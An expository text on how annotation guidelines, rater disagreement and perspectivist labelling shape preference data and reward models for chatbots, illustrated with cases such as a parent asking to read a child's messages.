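A developer might reply that it has every right to make these decisions. Somebody has to decide how the chatbot should answer the mother, and leaving it to raters only passes the decision to contractors nobody elected. Customers who dislike the result can use another chatbot.

The reply is right that Marta, Dev and Hana have no special authority over the daughter's privacy. Its point about customers is weaker because the daughter isn't a customer. Switching models may not help people with traditional values much either, since all 21 models in the five-country study leaned the same way in English.

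Buyl and colleagues accept that someone must exercise discretion, but they object that raters do so without the controls that legal systems place on judges, such as precedent and review. A developer who writes "decline to help with secret monitoring" and gives reasons makes a choice that others can criticise. If the developer only tells raters to avoid harm, the answer depends on which raters the developer happened to hire.

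Some developers have also asked the public how models should behave. OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) compared people's views with the company's specification, and OpenAI changed some of the text as a result. An earlier Anthropic project, Collective Constitutional AI, gathered principles from members of the public. Projects like these can show whether a rule has wide support among participants, but not that a majority is entitled to decide how much privacy the daughter should have.

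People's support for a general principle may also be a poor guide to how they judge particular cases. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response, although Kirk and colleagues note that the task's design may partly explain this. The 21 principles that conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs were seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI. Large majorities could endorse both "protect privacy" and "be helpful" without settling which should take priority when a mother wants to read her daughter's messages.

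The options offered matter as much in a public consultation as in a preference dataset. If a consultation offered only Responses B and C, the results could show strong support for a short refusal without recording that Marta wanted the chatbot to help.

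## The case for guidelines that settle on one answer

Suppose the developer of the mother's chatbot adds a rule to its guideline: "Decline to help anyone read a relative's messages in secret. Keep the refusal short and offer another way to help." Marta, Dev and Hana would all have to rank the three responses C, B, A, even though Marta would still think the chatbot should have helped and Dev would still want a full explanation. The case for such a rule is that the developer needs a consistent policy more than it needs to know each annotator's opinion.

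### From one response to one label

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The chatbot must behave in one way in a given case. It will either help the mother read the messages or decline.
2. The developer is answerable for what the chatbot does.
3. The developer hires raters to apply its policy, not to vote on it.
4. Two raters who apply the same policy correctly to the same pair will choose the same response. Labels should therefore converge, and a split means that a rater made a mistake or that the policy is incomplete.

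The first premise holds for any single conversation, but it doesn't require the same response for everyone, since the chatbot could adjust the length of a refusal to suit each user. The premise matters most when a response affects someone other than the user. If the chatbot helped some parents and refused others who made the same request in the same circumstances, each daughter's privacy would depend on luck.

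The second premise is hard to dispute. If a developer's chatbot had helped a stalker, the developer could hardly defend itself by reporting that two of three raters liked the response.

The third premise is more controversial. One argument for it is that a small panel of raters can easily misrepresent what most users prefer. If 60% of users prefer one response, a panel of five randomly chosen users will produce a majority for the other about 32% of the time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that a representative picture of people's beliefs about one item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. They also point out that social media companies moderate posts according to detailed content policies and so need training labels that follow them.

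But a developer that hasn't yet chosen a policy may want to know what people think. A town can set only one speed limit on a street, but if it surveys residents and tells them what to answer, it learns nothing about their views. The argument therefore applies to raters only once the developer has chosen a policy.

The conclusion also depends on the policy covering the pair being compared, and even long specifications leave some cases open. If two responses are equally acceptable under the policy, raters can agree on a tie.

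### Descriptive and prescriptive guidelines

Under a descriptive guideline, raters give their own judgement, so a split records a difference of opinion, while under a prescriptive guideline they apply one stated standard whatever they think of it. Röttger and colleagues, who introduced this distinction, don't consider either kind better in general. They object that most datasets use neither deliberately, so the resulting labels can't serve as a survey of opinion or as a consistent application of one standard.

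To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers had chosen difficult posts, on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Other instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
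| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Ignore personal feelings, and use a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Most of the 20-point gain in agreement is real, and not a result of the detailed guideline pushing nearly every post into one category. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 67% in the descriptive group and 71% in the prescriptive group, a difference of only about 4 points.

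The control group's results suggest that asking raters about "criteria" has little effect on agreement unless they have detailed criteria to apply. Control raters agreed no more than raters who gave personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. However, the control prompt also lacked the instruction to ignore personal feelings, so the guideline may not be the only reason for the higher agreement among raters who received it.

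The experiment is good evidence that a guideline can increase agreement on a contested question. The result may not fully extend to preference labels, because checking one short post against criteria is easier than weighing two long responses with different flaws. The experiment also didn't test whether the criteria were good.

Some disagreement also remained in the prescriptive group. Röttger and colleagues expect this, because every guideline has gaps and raters fill them with their own judgement. They still see an advantage in writing the standard down, since outsiders can then read and challenge it.

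### Shared categories and rubrics

People can also agree closely about values if they share a set of categories. For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues drew up seven categories of human values from philosophical literature, including "information seeking", "duty and accountability" and "well-being and peace". Five researchers from different disciplines practised using the categories and discussed them over several rounds, then independently labelled the same 200 items from Anthropic's preference data. Their agreement reached an alpha of 0.85.

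That agreement is high for such an abstract task, but the researchers were labelling which value a text expresses, not which response is better. Dev and Marta could both label Response B "duty and accountability" and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have given it. The five researchers had also discussed the categories at length, so a new group with only the written definitions might agree less.

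Rubrics, which list separate criteria for a response, come closer to preference labels. In *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many where the worse response was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each request, without seeing the responses. Two other people then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the recorded winner 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would give 50%.

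The content of a rubric therefore matters a great deal. The two people always had a rubric when they judged the pairs, so their results can't show how much the experts' rubrics helped them. AI judges worked both with and without rubrics, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the recorded winner in 56.4% of all pairs without a rubric and 85.3% with the experts' rubrics. However, a senior reviewer had removed criteria that seemed subjective or that the rubric's two writers didn't share, which made the rest easier to apply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

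One of their examples shows how a rubric can settle a reasonable disagreement. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the chatbot to ask for the rate, while a model's rubric favours a response that assumes 3% and does the calculation. Asking is sensible, but so is calculating with a clearly stated assumption, and the user's request doesn't determine which is better.

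A single general rubric may not be enough. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences between research reports little better than chance. Rubrics generated for each request did better, reaching about 65% accuracy when the researchers trained the generator on human preferences.

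The form of a rubric also affects the result. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall score, with analytic rubrics, which ask for a score on each criterion. For one set of essays, the human rankings under the two rubrics had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.656. Ignoring ties, this means about one in six pairs of essays switched order between the rubrics. A developer could get consistent labels from either rubric but would have to decide which order it wanted.

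### Agreement by stipulation

The easiest way to get consistent labels is a rule such as "always choose the shorter response". Annotators can apply it by counting words, so they will agree almost perfectly. But if a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, annotators following the rule will choose "Blot it" over a response that gives three useful steps.

The stipulation problem is that a guideline can produce agreement by replacing the question the developer cares about with an easier one. The labels are then reliable, but they don't measure what the developer wanted to know.

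Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes into categories of violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

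The distortion can be harder to notice. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Raters struggled to decide whether an interrupted exchange counted as one remark or three, so the team had them label longer passages to improve agreement. As a result, a claim about a woman's sexual desires that came up three times in a passage counted only once, although repetition may well influence a jury.

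Most of the managers in these interviews tried to reach high agreement because they felt outsiders wouldn't otherwise take their data seriously. Some of them did so even though they said high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. This pressure can also harm raters. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of people, even though the task was probably unclear.

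A defender of prescriptive guidelines can accept all this and answer that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. A developer should also sometimes stipulate which response counts as better. For a chatbot on a watch, for example, the shorter response may be the better one. But agreement under the rule is not evidence that the rule picks better responses.

Before adopting a rule, a developer can check for the worst cases by applying it to a sample of pairs and asking people who haven't read it whether the results make sense. Ordinary viewers would have noticed the problem with the home videos. The check won't settle whether to help the mother, because people who haven't read the rule will disagree about that too.

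### Matching labels and matching judgements

Under the rule against secret monitoring, Marta and Hana both choose Response C over Response A. They agree that A breaks the rule, but they still disagree about whether the chatbot should help. The developer can use their labels to train the chatbot to follow its policy, but not as evidence that people support the policy.

The same applies to the hate speech experiment. The prescriptive group had instructions to ignore personal feelings, so their 93.7% agreement doesn't show that they came to share a view of what is hateful.

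Labels can also match when raters apply different rules. Suppose Hana chooses C over A because A helps with secret monitoring, while a colleague chooses C only because it is shorter. If the model then produces a one-line version of A, the colleague may switch to the new version. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which parts of the guideline they relied on for each label, so a developer can see whether two people chose the same response for the same reason.

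A clearer guideline can increase agreement without bringing the labels any closer to the intended standard. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI models as judges. They identified the parts of a rubric on which the judges disagreed most, and one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote those parts without seeing any human labels. For news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to about 0.65. Rewriting the same number of other parts, chosen at random, produced little of this gain, so the identified parts probably did cause the disagreement.

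However, the judges' correlation with human experts' ratings didn't improve. It changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). In tests on medical conversations and general dialogue, agreement between the judges didn't rise enough to meet the researchers' own criteria for an effect.

The model that rewrote the rubric had no information about what the experts meant, so its version could easily have used a reading they would reject. A developer who knows which reading was intended is better able to write the right standard. But a developer who picks whichever wording raises agreement most has no more reason to expect the right standard than if the model had chosen the wording.

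### Shared mistakes, unwritten criteria and faulty repairs

Critics of convergence can point out that raters who agree may both be wrong. The reviewers for *Beyond the Keyword* changed 120 (23.5%) of the labels on which two raters had agreed, but 96 of those changes were in one badly defined category for posts that fitted nowhere else. Its instructions mentioned news reports, which also fitted the category for social and political anxiety. In the other categories, the reviewers changed only 24 of 322 agreed labels, or about 7%.

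A defender of prescriptive guidelines could therefore say that the main problem was a contradiction in the text, which a better guideline would fix. The reviewers could call a label mistaken only because they had a guideline to check it against.

The reply is reasonable, but the reviewers' labels were not easy to reproduce either. Another rater labelled a random sample of 200 posts using the written guideline, which included an explicit rule for news reports, and matched the reviewed labels on only 60.5% of them. The rater matched 75.5% of the labels where the record showed a verified consensus and 43.6% where the reviewers had settled a disagreement. Some of the reviewed labels may reflect the reviewers' own judgement more than the guideline.

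A different objection is that good judges can't write down all their criteria. In their study of business proposals, Lin and colleagues adjusted a model to imitate each of nine experts, first using only the expert's background. When they added the expert's stated criteria, the model's accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. If the criteria had captured how the experts judged, accuracy should have risen.

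This is weak evidence about human raters. The model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and the researchers inserted the criteria by editing its parameters, which is very different from giving a person a guideline to read. The largest drop was 13 percentage points, but several were so small that one to three scores could account for them. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and they were inconsistent when they rescored proposals.

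Written instructions can help stronger models. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), Kim, Kim and Aizawa had models mark names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. Adding the original guidelines for human annotators to the prompt improved every model on every dataset. On one dataset, GPT-5's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed terms and false alarms, rose from 0.46 to 0.73. But what counts as a disease name is easier to define than what makes a business idea promising, so these results don't refute the objection for matters of taste or professional judgement.

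The same study also shows that fixing a guideline can cause new errors. Kim and colleagues had models compare their labels for ten abstracts with the correct ones and then revise the guidelines. GPT-5 had missed seven general terms for diseases, often when they appeared in lists of a patient's symptoms. A new rule about such lists reduced the misses to one and corrected some errors of another kind, but it produced false positives, including one in a sentence about a disorder characterised by copper accumulation. Across all the models and datasets, the revisions raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03.

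A preference guideline could go wrong in the same way. "Penalise worn phrases" would help a rater who hadn't noticed the cliché in a poem about a refrigerator, but it would also count against a good parody of a greeting card. The usual precaution is to keep a set of settled cases and check them after every revision. Kim and colleagues gave their models some correctly labelled examples to preserve and discarded any revision that didn't improve the overall score. They note that the field still has no standard procedure for checking the quality of a guideline.

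### Where convergence is right

Kraus and Kroll suggest using the type of task to decide whether guidelines should settle on one answer. If raters are counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, there is one correct answer and any disagreement is a mistake. If they are describing an unclear image, some reasonable disagreement will remain even when the guidelines define the categories well. If they are identifying sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement. They also warn that overly rigid rules can stop raters from using what they know about the world.

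Convergence in preference labels is clearly right when a response can be checked against a fact or an explicit instruction. A history that puts the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1991 has the wrong date, even if a rater likes its prose. If a user asks for exactly 100 words in Portuguese, raters should agree that 300 words in Spanish doesn't meet the request.

Settling on one answer can also be right when raters' values differ, if inconsistent answers would put someone in danger. Two people who describe the same crushing chest pain should both get advice to call an ambulance, even if some raters find the advice alarmist. The model should refuse every request for help with trafficking children. The developer doesn't need to survey raters to make either decision.

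*RubricBench* includes a less extreme case, in which a user asks for a fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The experts' rubric requires a short refusal, but a model's rubric rewards sensory detail. Across all the safety pairs, AI judges chose the recorded winner only 25% to 39% of the time with rubrics written by models, which is worse than guessing, and 89% to 95% of the time with the experts' rubrics. The judges could apply a rule about when to refuse only if someone wrote it for them.

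The argument is much weaker for the two poems about the refrigerator, because the chatbot can write a warm one for Ines and a spare one for Tom without affecting anyone else.

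## The case for recording disagreement as information

A developer who wants the chatbot to write a warm poem for Ines and a spare one for Tom has to know that they disagreed. Many datasets don't show this, because the developer collects several labels for each pair of responses and keeps only the most common one. Perspectivists argue that developers should keep the individual labels and learn from the differences. Perspectivists developed this view mostly in projects that label texts and images, before anyone applied it to chatbot preferences.

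### How the idea developed

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowdworkers which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a medical sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Workers split on another sentence, which said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it. Aroyo and Welty argue that the split is useful because it shows that the sentence is vague and should count for less when a developer trains or tests a model.

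"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" lists seven "myths" about labelling, including the belief that more detailed guidelines help. Its counterexample is a 2002 project whose guidelines took more than a year to write. Raters had to assume that geographical relations never change, so they had to record that Monica Lewinsky was in Washington from a sentence saying she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The rule would produce matching labels, but for a reading that many people would reject.

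Aroyo and Welty also tested how many raters a developer needs. The overall distribution of answers looked the same with 20 raters per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. In further tests, 15 was the lowest number that gave a stable result. Preference datasets often have three to five raters per pair. Even 15 raters give only a rough estimate for a single pair. If they split 60–40, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points.

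The paper's claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative goes further than this evidence supports. Aroyo and Welty report that the crowd's labels were 81% accurate and the medical experts' 79%, which makes sense only if some labels are correct. A developer can accept that the DDT sentence is vague and still hold that other statements are true regardless of perspective, such as that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

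A split among a few raters might disappear with a larger group. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) checked this by showing each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 crowdworkers. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. Given "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water", they should be sure that she is outside, sure that she isn't in her living room, and undecided about whether her hair is brown. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

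If raters all aim at one true answer and miss it by chance, their ratings should form a single peak. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each sentence pair and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single peak and one that could have several. They then checked which curve better predicted the ten ratings. For most pairs, the two curves did equally well. Where they differed, the curve with several peaks nearly always predicted better, so the splits were not an accident of who happened to answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

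However, a split can be reproducible even if one side isn't defensible. If a large crowd split over what "concise" meant, adding raters would only make the two peaks in the ratings clearer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions brief because they wanted to study how people draw inferences naturally. The disagreements persisted when they varied the amount of context, which makes missing context a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out vague instructions.

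Plank proposed the name "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors. In one of her examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the answer "I'm just mad at my agent", which a rater could reasonably label as a yes or a no. Researchers had discussed such cases since at least 2005, but they used different names and rarely drew on work from other groups. Plank divides their methods into those that resolve variation, by merging labels or dropping pairs with low agreement, and those that embrace it, by learning from the individual labels.

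She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. "Variation" suits Ines and Tom, who can both be right about which poem they like. It suits Marta and Dev less well, because they want incompatible policies on secret monitoring and each thinks the other is wrong.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, developed these ideas into a general programme with recommendations and a research agenda. They apply it even to tasks that people usually consider objective, such as medical decisions. The older practice continues, however. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) searched research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

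### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza and his co-authors distinguish weak from strong perspectivism, as Sirotkina (2026) summarises in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*. Under weak perspectivism, a developer accepts that raters differ and may give some of them more weight, but still produces one label. Under strong perspectivism, the developer keeps the whole set of labels and trains models to predict the set or what each group would say. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, where the weak version considers several perspectives only during labelling and the strong version carries them through to the model's output.

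Suppose five raters compare the two bear stories, and the developer knows from repeated labels how often each agrees with herself.

| Rater | Preferred story | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lively | 60% |
| 2 | Lively | 60% |
| 3 | Lively | 60% |
| 4 | Plain | 95% |
| 5 | Plain | 95% |

A simple majority vote gives "lively". A weak perspectivist might weight each vote by the annotator's self-agreement. The totals are then 1.8 for the lively story and 1.9 for the plain one, so the recorded label would be "plain". A strong perspectivist would keep all five rows.

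Giving more weight to steady, careful raters makes sense if one of the stories contains a mistake they are more likely to notice. It is harder to justify when the disagreement is about taste, because a rater's consistency doesn't make her taste more important than anyone else's.

Sirotkina links the weak version to the belief that there is a correct answer, and the strong version to the belief that several answers are valid. A developer could hold neither belief and still store all five rows, just to be able to change the weights later.

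### The argument for keeping individual labels

The argument for perspectivism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some pairs of responses have several defensible labels.
2. A merged label doesn't show which pairs these are.
3. The missing information matters to people who use the chatbot or whom its responses affect.
4. Developers should therefore keep the individual labels.

Merged labels hide how much raters disagreed, since votes of five to nil and three to two both become "lively". Recording "60% lively" would show the split, but not whether the raters had firm tastes or were unsure. The developer needs to know which rater gave which label and, ideally, which label she gave when she saw the pair again.

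How well the other two premises hold depends on the cause of the split.

| Cause of the split | Are several labels defensible? | Does the missing information matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A rater contradicts herself | Not necessarily, since she may have no view | A little, as a sign that the choice is close |
| Taste | Yes | Yes, because users' tastes differ too |
| Unknown user | Only until someone identifies the user | Yes, if the label comes with the user the rater had in mind |
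| Different flaws | Yes, if more than one set of weights is reasonable | Yes, though separate scores would show more |
| Contested values | Yes, in the sense that reasonable people defend each | Yes, including to people outside the conversation |
| Slip, missed error or gap in the guideline | No | Only as a warning to correct the label or the guideline |

The case for recording disagreement is strongest when raters differ in taste, because the chatbot can use the information without harming anyone. It is weakest when raters contradict themselves, and a rater with no real opinion has no perspective to preserve. When raters disagree about contested values, the developer has a reason to record each label but not to act on it. For example, a developer can record that Marta wants the chatbot to help parents read their children's messages and still refuse to let the chatbot do so.

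Sirotkina offers some evidence that merging labels can hide important information. She trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults to predict how different groups would judge a new image. She then applied it to protest photographs that an earlier study had scored for violence. The model predicted that Republicans and conservatives would view the photographs with higher violence scores more favourably. Someone with only the violence scores would have missed this pattern. But the groups' reactions to these photographs are predictions, and nobody has shown that preferences between chatbot responses differ between the same groups.

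Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, add that merged labels don't represent all raters equally well, citing research in which these labels agreed disproportionately with white raters. They also point out that a majority vote counts everyone equally, even though people differ in how much they know about a subject and how much a model's decisions affect them.

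Even a developer who doubts these arguments has a practical reason to keep individual labels, since they can be merged at any time but can't be recovered from a merged label. This reason is stronger for keeping existing labels than for buying more, because keeping them costs little, while collecting 15 labels per pair costs about five times as much as collecting three.

The developer should also keep the exact question that raters answered. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. Without a record of the question, a later researcher could mistake this effect for a difference of opinion.

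### Telling mistakes from perspectives

If every label counts as a perspective, then mistakes, such as a click on the wrong recipe, count as perspectives too. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping all labels because every labelling project contains some noise. Plank agrees that separating errors from real variation is important and says researchers have largely overlooked it.

Aroyo and Welty flagged a worker as low-quality if she consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also catch the only rater who recognises a phrase from her own community. Fleisig and colleagues warn against confusing statistical bias with prejudice. A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but she may be unprejudiced and better informed than the others.

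Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tried to keep the differences between groups while removing careless labels. Their statistical model assumes that each group of raters has one true label for each item. Rater j gives her group's label with probability θⱼ. Otherwise she labels carelessly, and ξⱼ(a) is the chance that she then picks label a. The total probability that she gives label a is:

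P(a) = θⱼ × [1 if a is her group's label, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a)

Suppose three younger raters choose the lively bear story and two older raters choose the plain one. Each rater has θ = 0.9 and picks either story equally often when careless, so she gives her group's label 95% of the time and the other label 5%. If both stories were equally likely beforehand to be the older group's choice, the odds that the group's choice is the plain one are 0.95² to 0.05², or 361 to 1. An earlier method called MACE assumes one true label for all raters. With the same figures, it would give odds of 19 to 1 for the lively story and treat both older raters' labels as careless.

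One older rater with θ = 0.5 would leave much more doubt, since the odds for her choice would be only 3 to 1. In practice θ is also unknown, so the program has to estimate it from each rater's other labels.

The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 raters, with 20% in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed about more items, the older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

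Small groups remained a problem. In another simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and raters were careless 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its true labels, a useful gain over the 80% that copying the majority's true labels would get right. When the minority made up only 10%, reaching the same accuracy would take more than 15 labels per item. One reason is that if a developer picks five of the 150 raters at random for each item, about 59% of items get no rater from a minority that small.

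The simulated raters also fitted the method's assumptions perfectly, which real raters may not. When Ivey and colleagues trained models on real data, separating raters by demographic group improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that the groups didn't differ systematically in what they found offensive. Individuals could still disagree, for example about whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is offensive.

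The method can't preserve that kind of disagreement, because it can separate carelessness from a group's shared view but not from an individual's taste. If Ines and Tom belong to the same group, it must treat one of their differing labels as careless.

Other checks don't depend on groups. Fleisig and colleagues suggest testing whether raters agree with themselves, giving them several qualifying rounds, and including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. Asking raters to review their own explanations, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, would also help. These checks take more time than applying a formula, but they don't classify a rater as careless merely for disagreeing with others.

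### Raters, users and demographic groups

Even careful raters may not resemble the people who use the chatbot. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, are disproportionately white and young. A few active workers can also supply most of a dataset's labels if the developer doesn't limit how many each person gives.

Raters who don't represent the users skew merged labels too, but individual labels allow a partial correction. Suppose 80% of raters are under 40 and choose the lively story 75% of the time, while the rest are over 40 and choose it 25% of the time. The lively story then gets 65% of the labels. If the chatbot's users are split equally between the two age groups, reweighting the labels to match gives 50%. The correction works only if the developer recorded the raters' ages and older raters resemble older users, and it can't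 add the views of people who weren't asked.

Age may also be the wrong thing to record, since raters' traits explained little of the variation in PluriHarms. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which none of gender, age, education or sexual orientation predicted disagreement about hate speech well on its own. In other work, people's social media use and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal in predicting disagreement. Asking for age and gender also wouldn't have explained a case that Fleisig and colleagues describe, in which Venezuelan workers' image labels looked like errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

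The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual shares the average view of her group. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, concludes that group identity matters in some tasks, particularly socially sensitive ones, but explains little in others. A developer who used one older rater to represent all older users would therefore often be wrong.

Fleisig and colleagues reply that it is still worth hearing from different groups, even if they often agree, and that developers should ask raters about whatever is likely to divide them on the task. For the bear stories, developers might ask whether raters read to children. Another proposal is to group raters by their past choices. But a program that does this may find groups even in random labels, so developers should check that the groups also predict labels that weren't used to form them.

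More detailed records also contain more personal data. Ivey and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this risk, while Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting more opinions from minority groups can burden people who get no better service in return.

### Resolvable and irreducible disagreement

Several 2026 papers propose ways to separate the disagreements worth keeping from those worth fixing. Sirotkina lists four resolvable sources of disagreement: overlapping categories, poor or incomplete material, bad task design, and differences in rater competence when an answer can be verified. She treats disagreement as irreducible only when it follows social identity, such as party, race or gender. She describes the boundary as a continuum and says many items contain both kinds.

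Khurana and colleagues distinguish ambiguous inputs, which lack information a reader needs, from "polyphonic" ones, which are clear but open to several valid views. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because everyone understands it, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. A model should identify the possible readings of an ambiguous input and represent the different views on a polyphonic one. After examining 64 papers, they conclude that researchers have neglected this distinction.

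Xu and Jurgens group sources of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater, and ask whether each produces systematic or random variation. Only systematic variation gives a model something to learn. They also note that the sources interact, so a text can be clear for one task and ambiguous for another.

The three schemes sort some of the earlier examples differently.

| Example | Sirotkina | Khurana and colleagues | Xu and Jurgens |
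|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of "concise" in a guideline | Resolvable | Ambiguous task | Task |
| "Explain Schrödinger's cat" from an unknown user | Resolvable | Ambiguous input | Data |
| Two poems about a refrigerator | No clear place | Polyphonic input | Rater |
| Secretly reading a daughter's messages | Irreducible, if views follow identity | Polyphonic input | Rater |

Sirotkina's scheme has no obvious category for the disagreement between Ines and Tom, who could belong to all the same social groups and still like different poems. This may be because the scheme was designed for political images. Calling the Schrödinger's cat request resolvable is also only partly right, because a guideline can't identify every user in advance. For preference labels, the distinction between ambiguity and polyphony is probably the most useful, because it helps a developer decide whether to find out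 more about the user or to expect different answers from well-informed people.

Calling disagreement "irreducible" can also mislead. A prescriptive guideline can make raters give matching labels on almost any question, even if they still disagree, so the word can describe only the differences between their views.

### The decision that remains

A developer who keeps every label still has to decide what the chatbot will say to the mother. Fleisig and colleagues sympathise with perspectivism but make a similar criticism, finding that perspectivist researchers don't always state whose views should count, how much weight each should get, or which answers are unacceptable. A rater may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and somebody has to set that limit. If nobody does so openly, people who object to it will struggle to find out where it came from.

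Fleisig and colleagues recommend choosing openly between more democratic and more expert-driven methods. It would be unreasonable to ask people without medical training to do labeling that requires medical knowledge, but every member of a community should have a say in its rules. Developers who use a majority vote by default are also choosing a method.

Developers still have to choose when a chatbot should personalise its answers, because personalisation works well for explaining science at different levels but could also confirm a user's false beliefs. Another option is to present every view in one response. Khurana and colleagues want models to represent minority views, but they acknowledge that a long list can overwhelm the user, and they leave open whether to include an opinion that only one person holds.

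Individual labels can still improve the decision. A developer can use them to see which raters a rule overrules, and sometimes to find a response that nobody had offered. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one rater wants a response that doesn't discriminate and another wants a concise one. They may disagree about the two responses they were shown, but a response with both qualities could satisfy them both. In the mother's case, a short refusal that offers to explain the reasons might satisfy Hana and Dev, but it wouldn't satisfy Marta, however her label was stored.

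## What a reward model learns from split labels

A developer can keep every rater's label and still train a chatbot that behaves as if everyone agreed. The reward model learns from the labels to give each response a single score, and the next stage of training pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring response even when the scores are close.

### A 60/40 split in the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose the people who ask a chatbot to explain Schrödinger's cat are 40% children, 40% physics students and 20% novelists, and they label the responses themselves. The students prefer Response 1, which is about quantum measurement. The children and novelists prefer Response 2, a simple story about a cat in a box, so the labels split 60/40 in favour of Response 2.

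If the reward model gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(Response 2 preferred) = exp(r₂) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. To match the labels, the gap must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. No information about the split has been lost yet, because putting 0.41 back into the formula gives 60% again.

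The split disappears in the assistant's training, which balances high scores against the usual penalty for departing from the starting version (the reference model). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution to this trade-off. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal assistant produces response y with a probability proportional to:

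(reference model's probability of y) × exp(r(y) / β)

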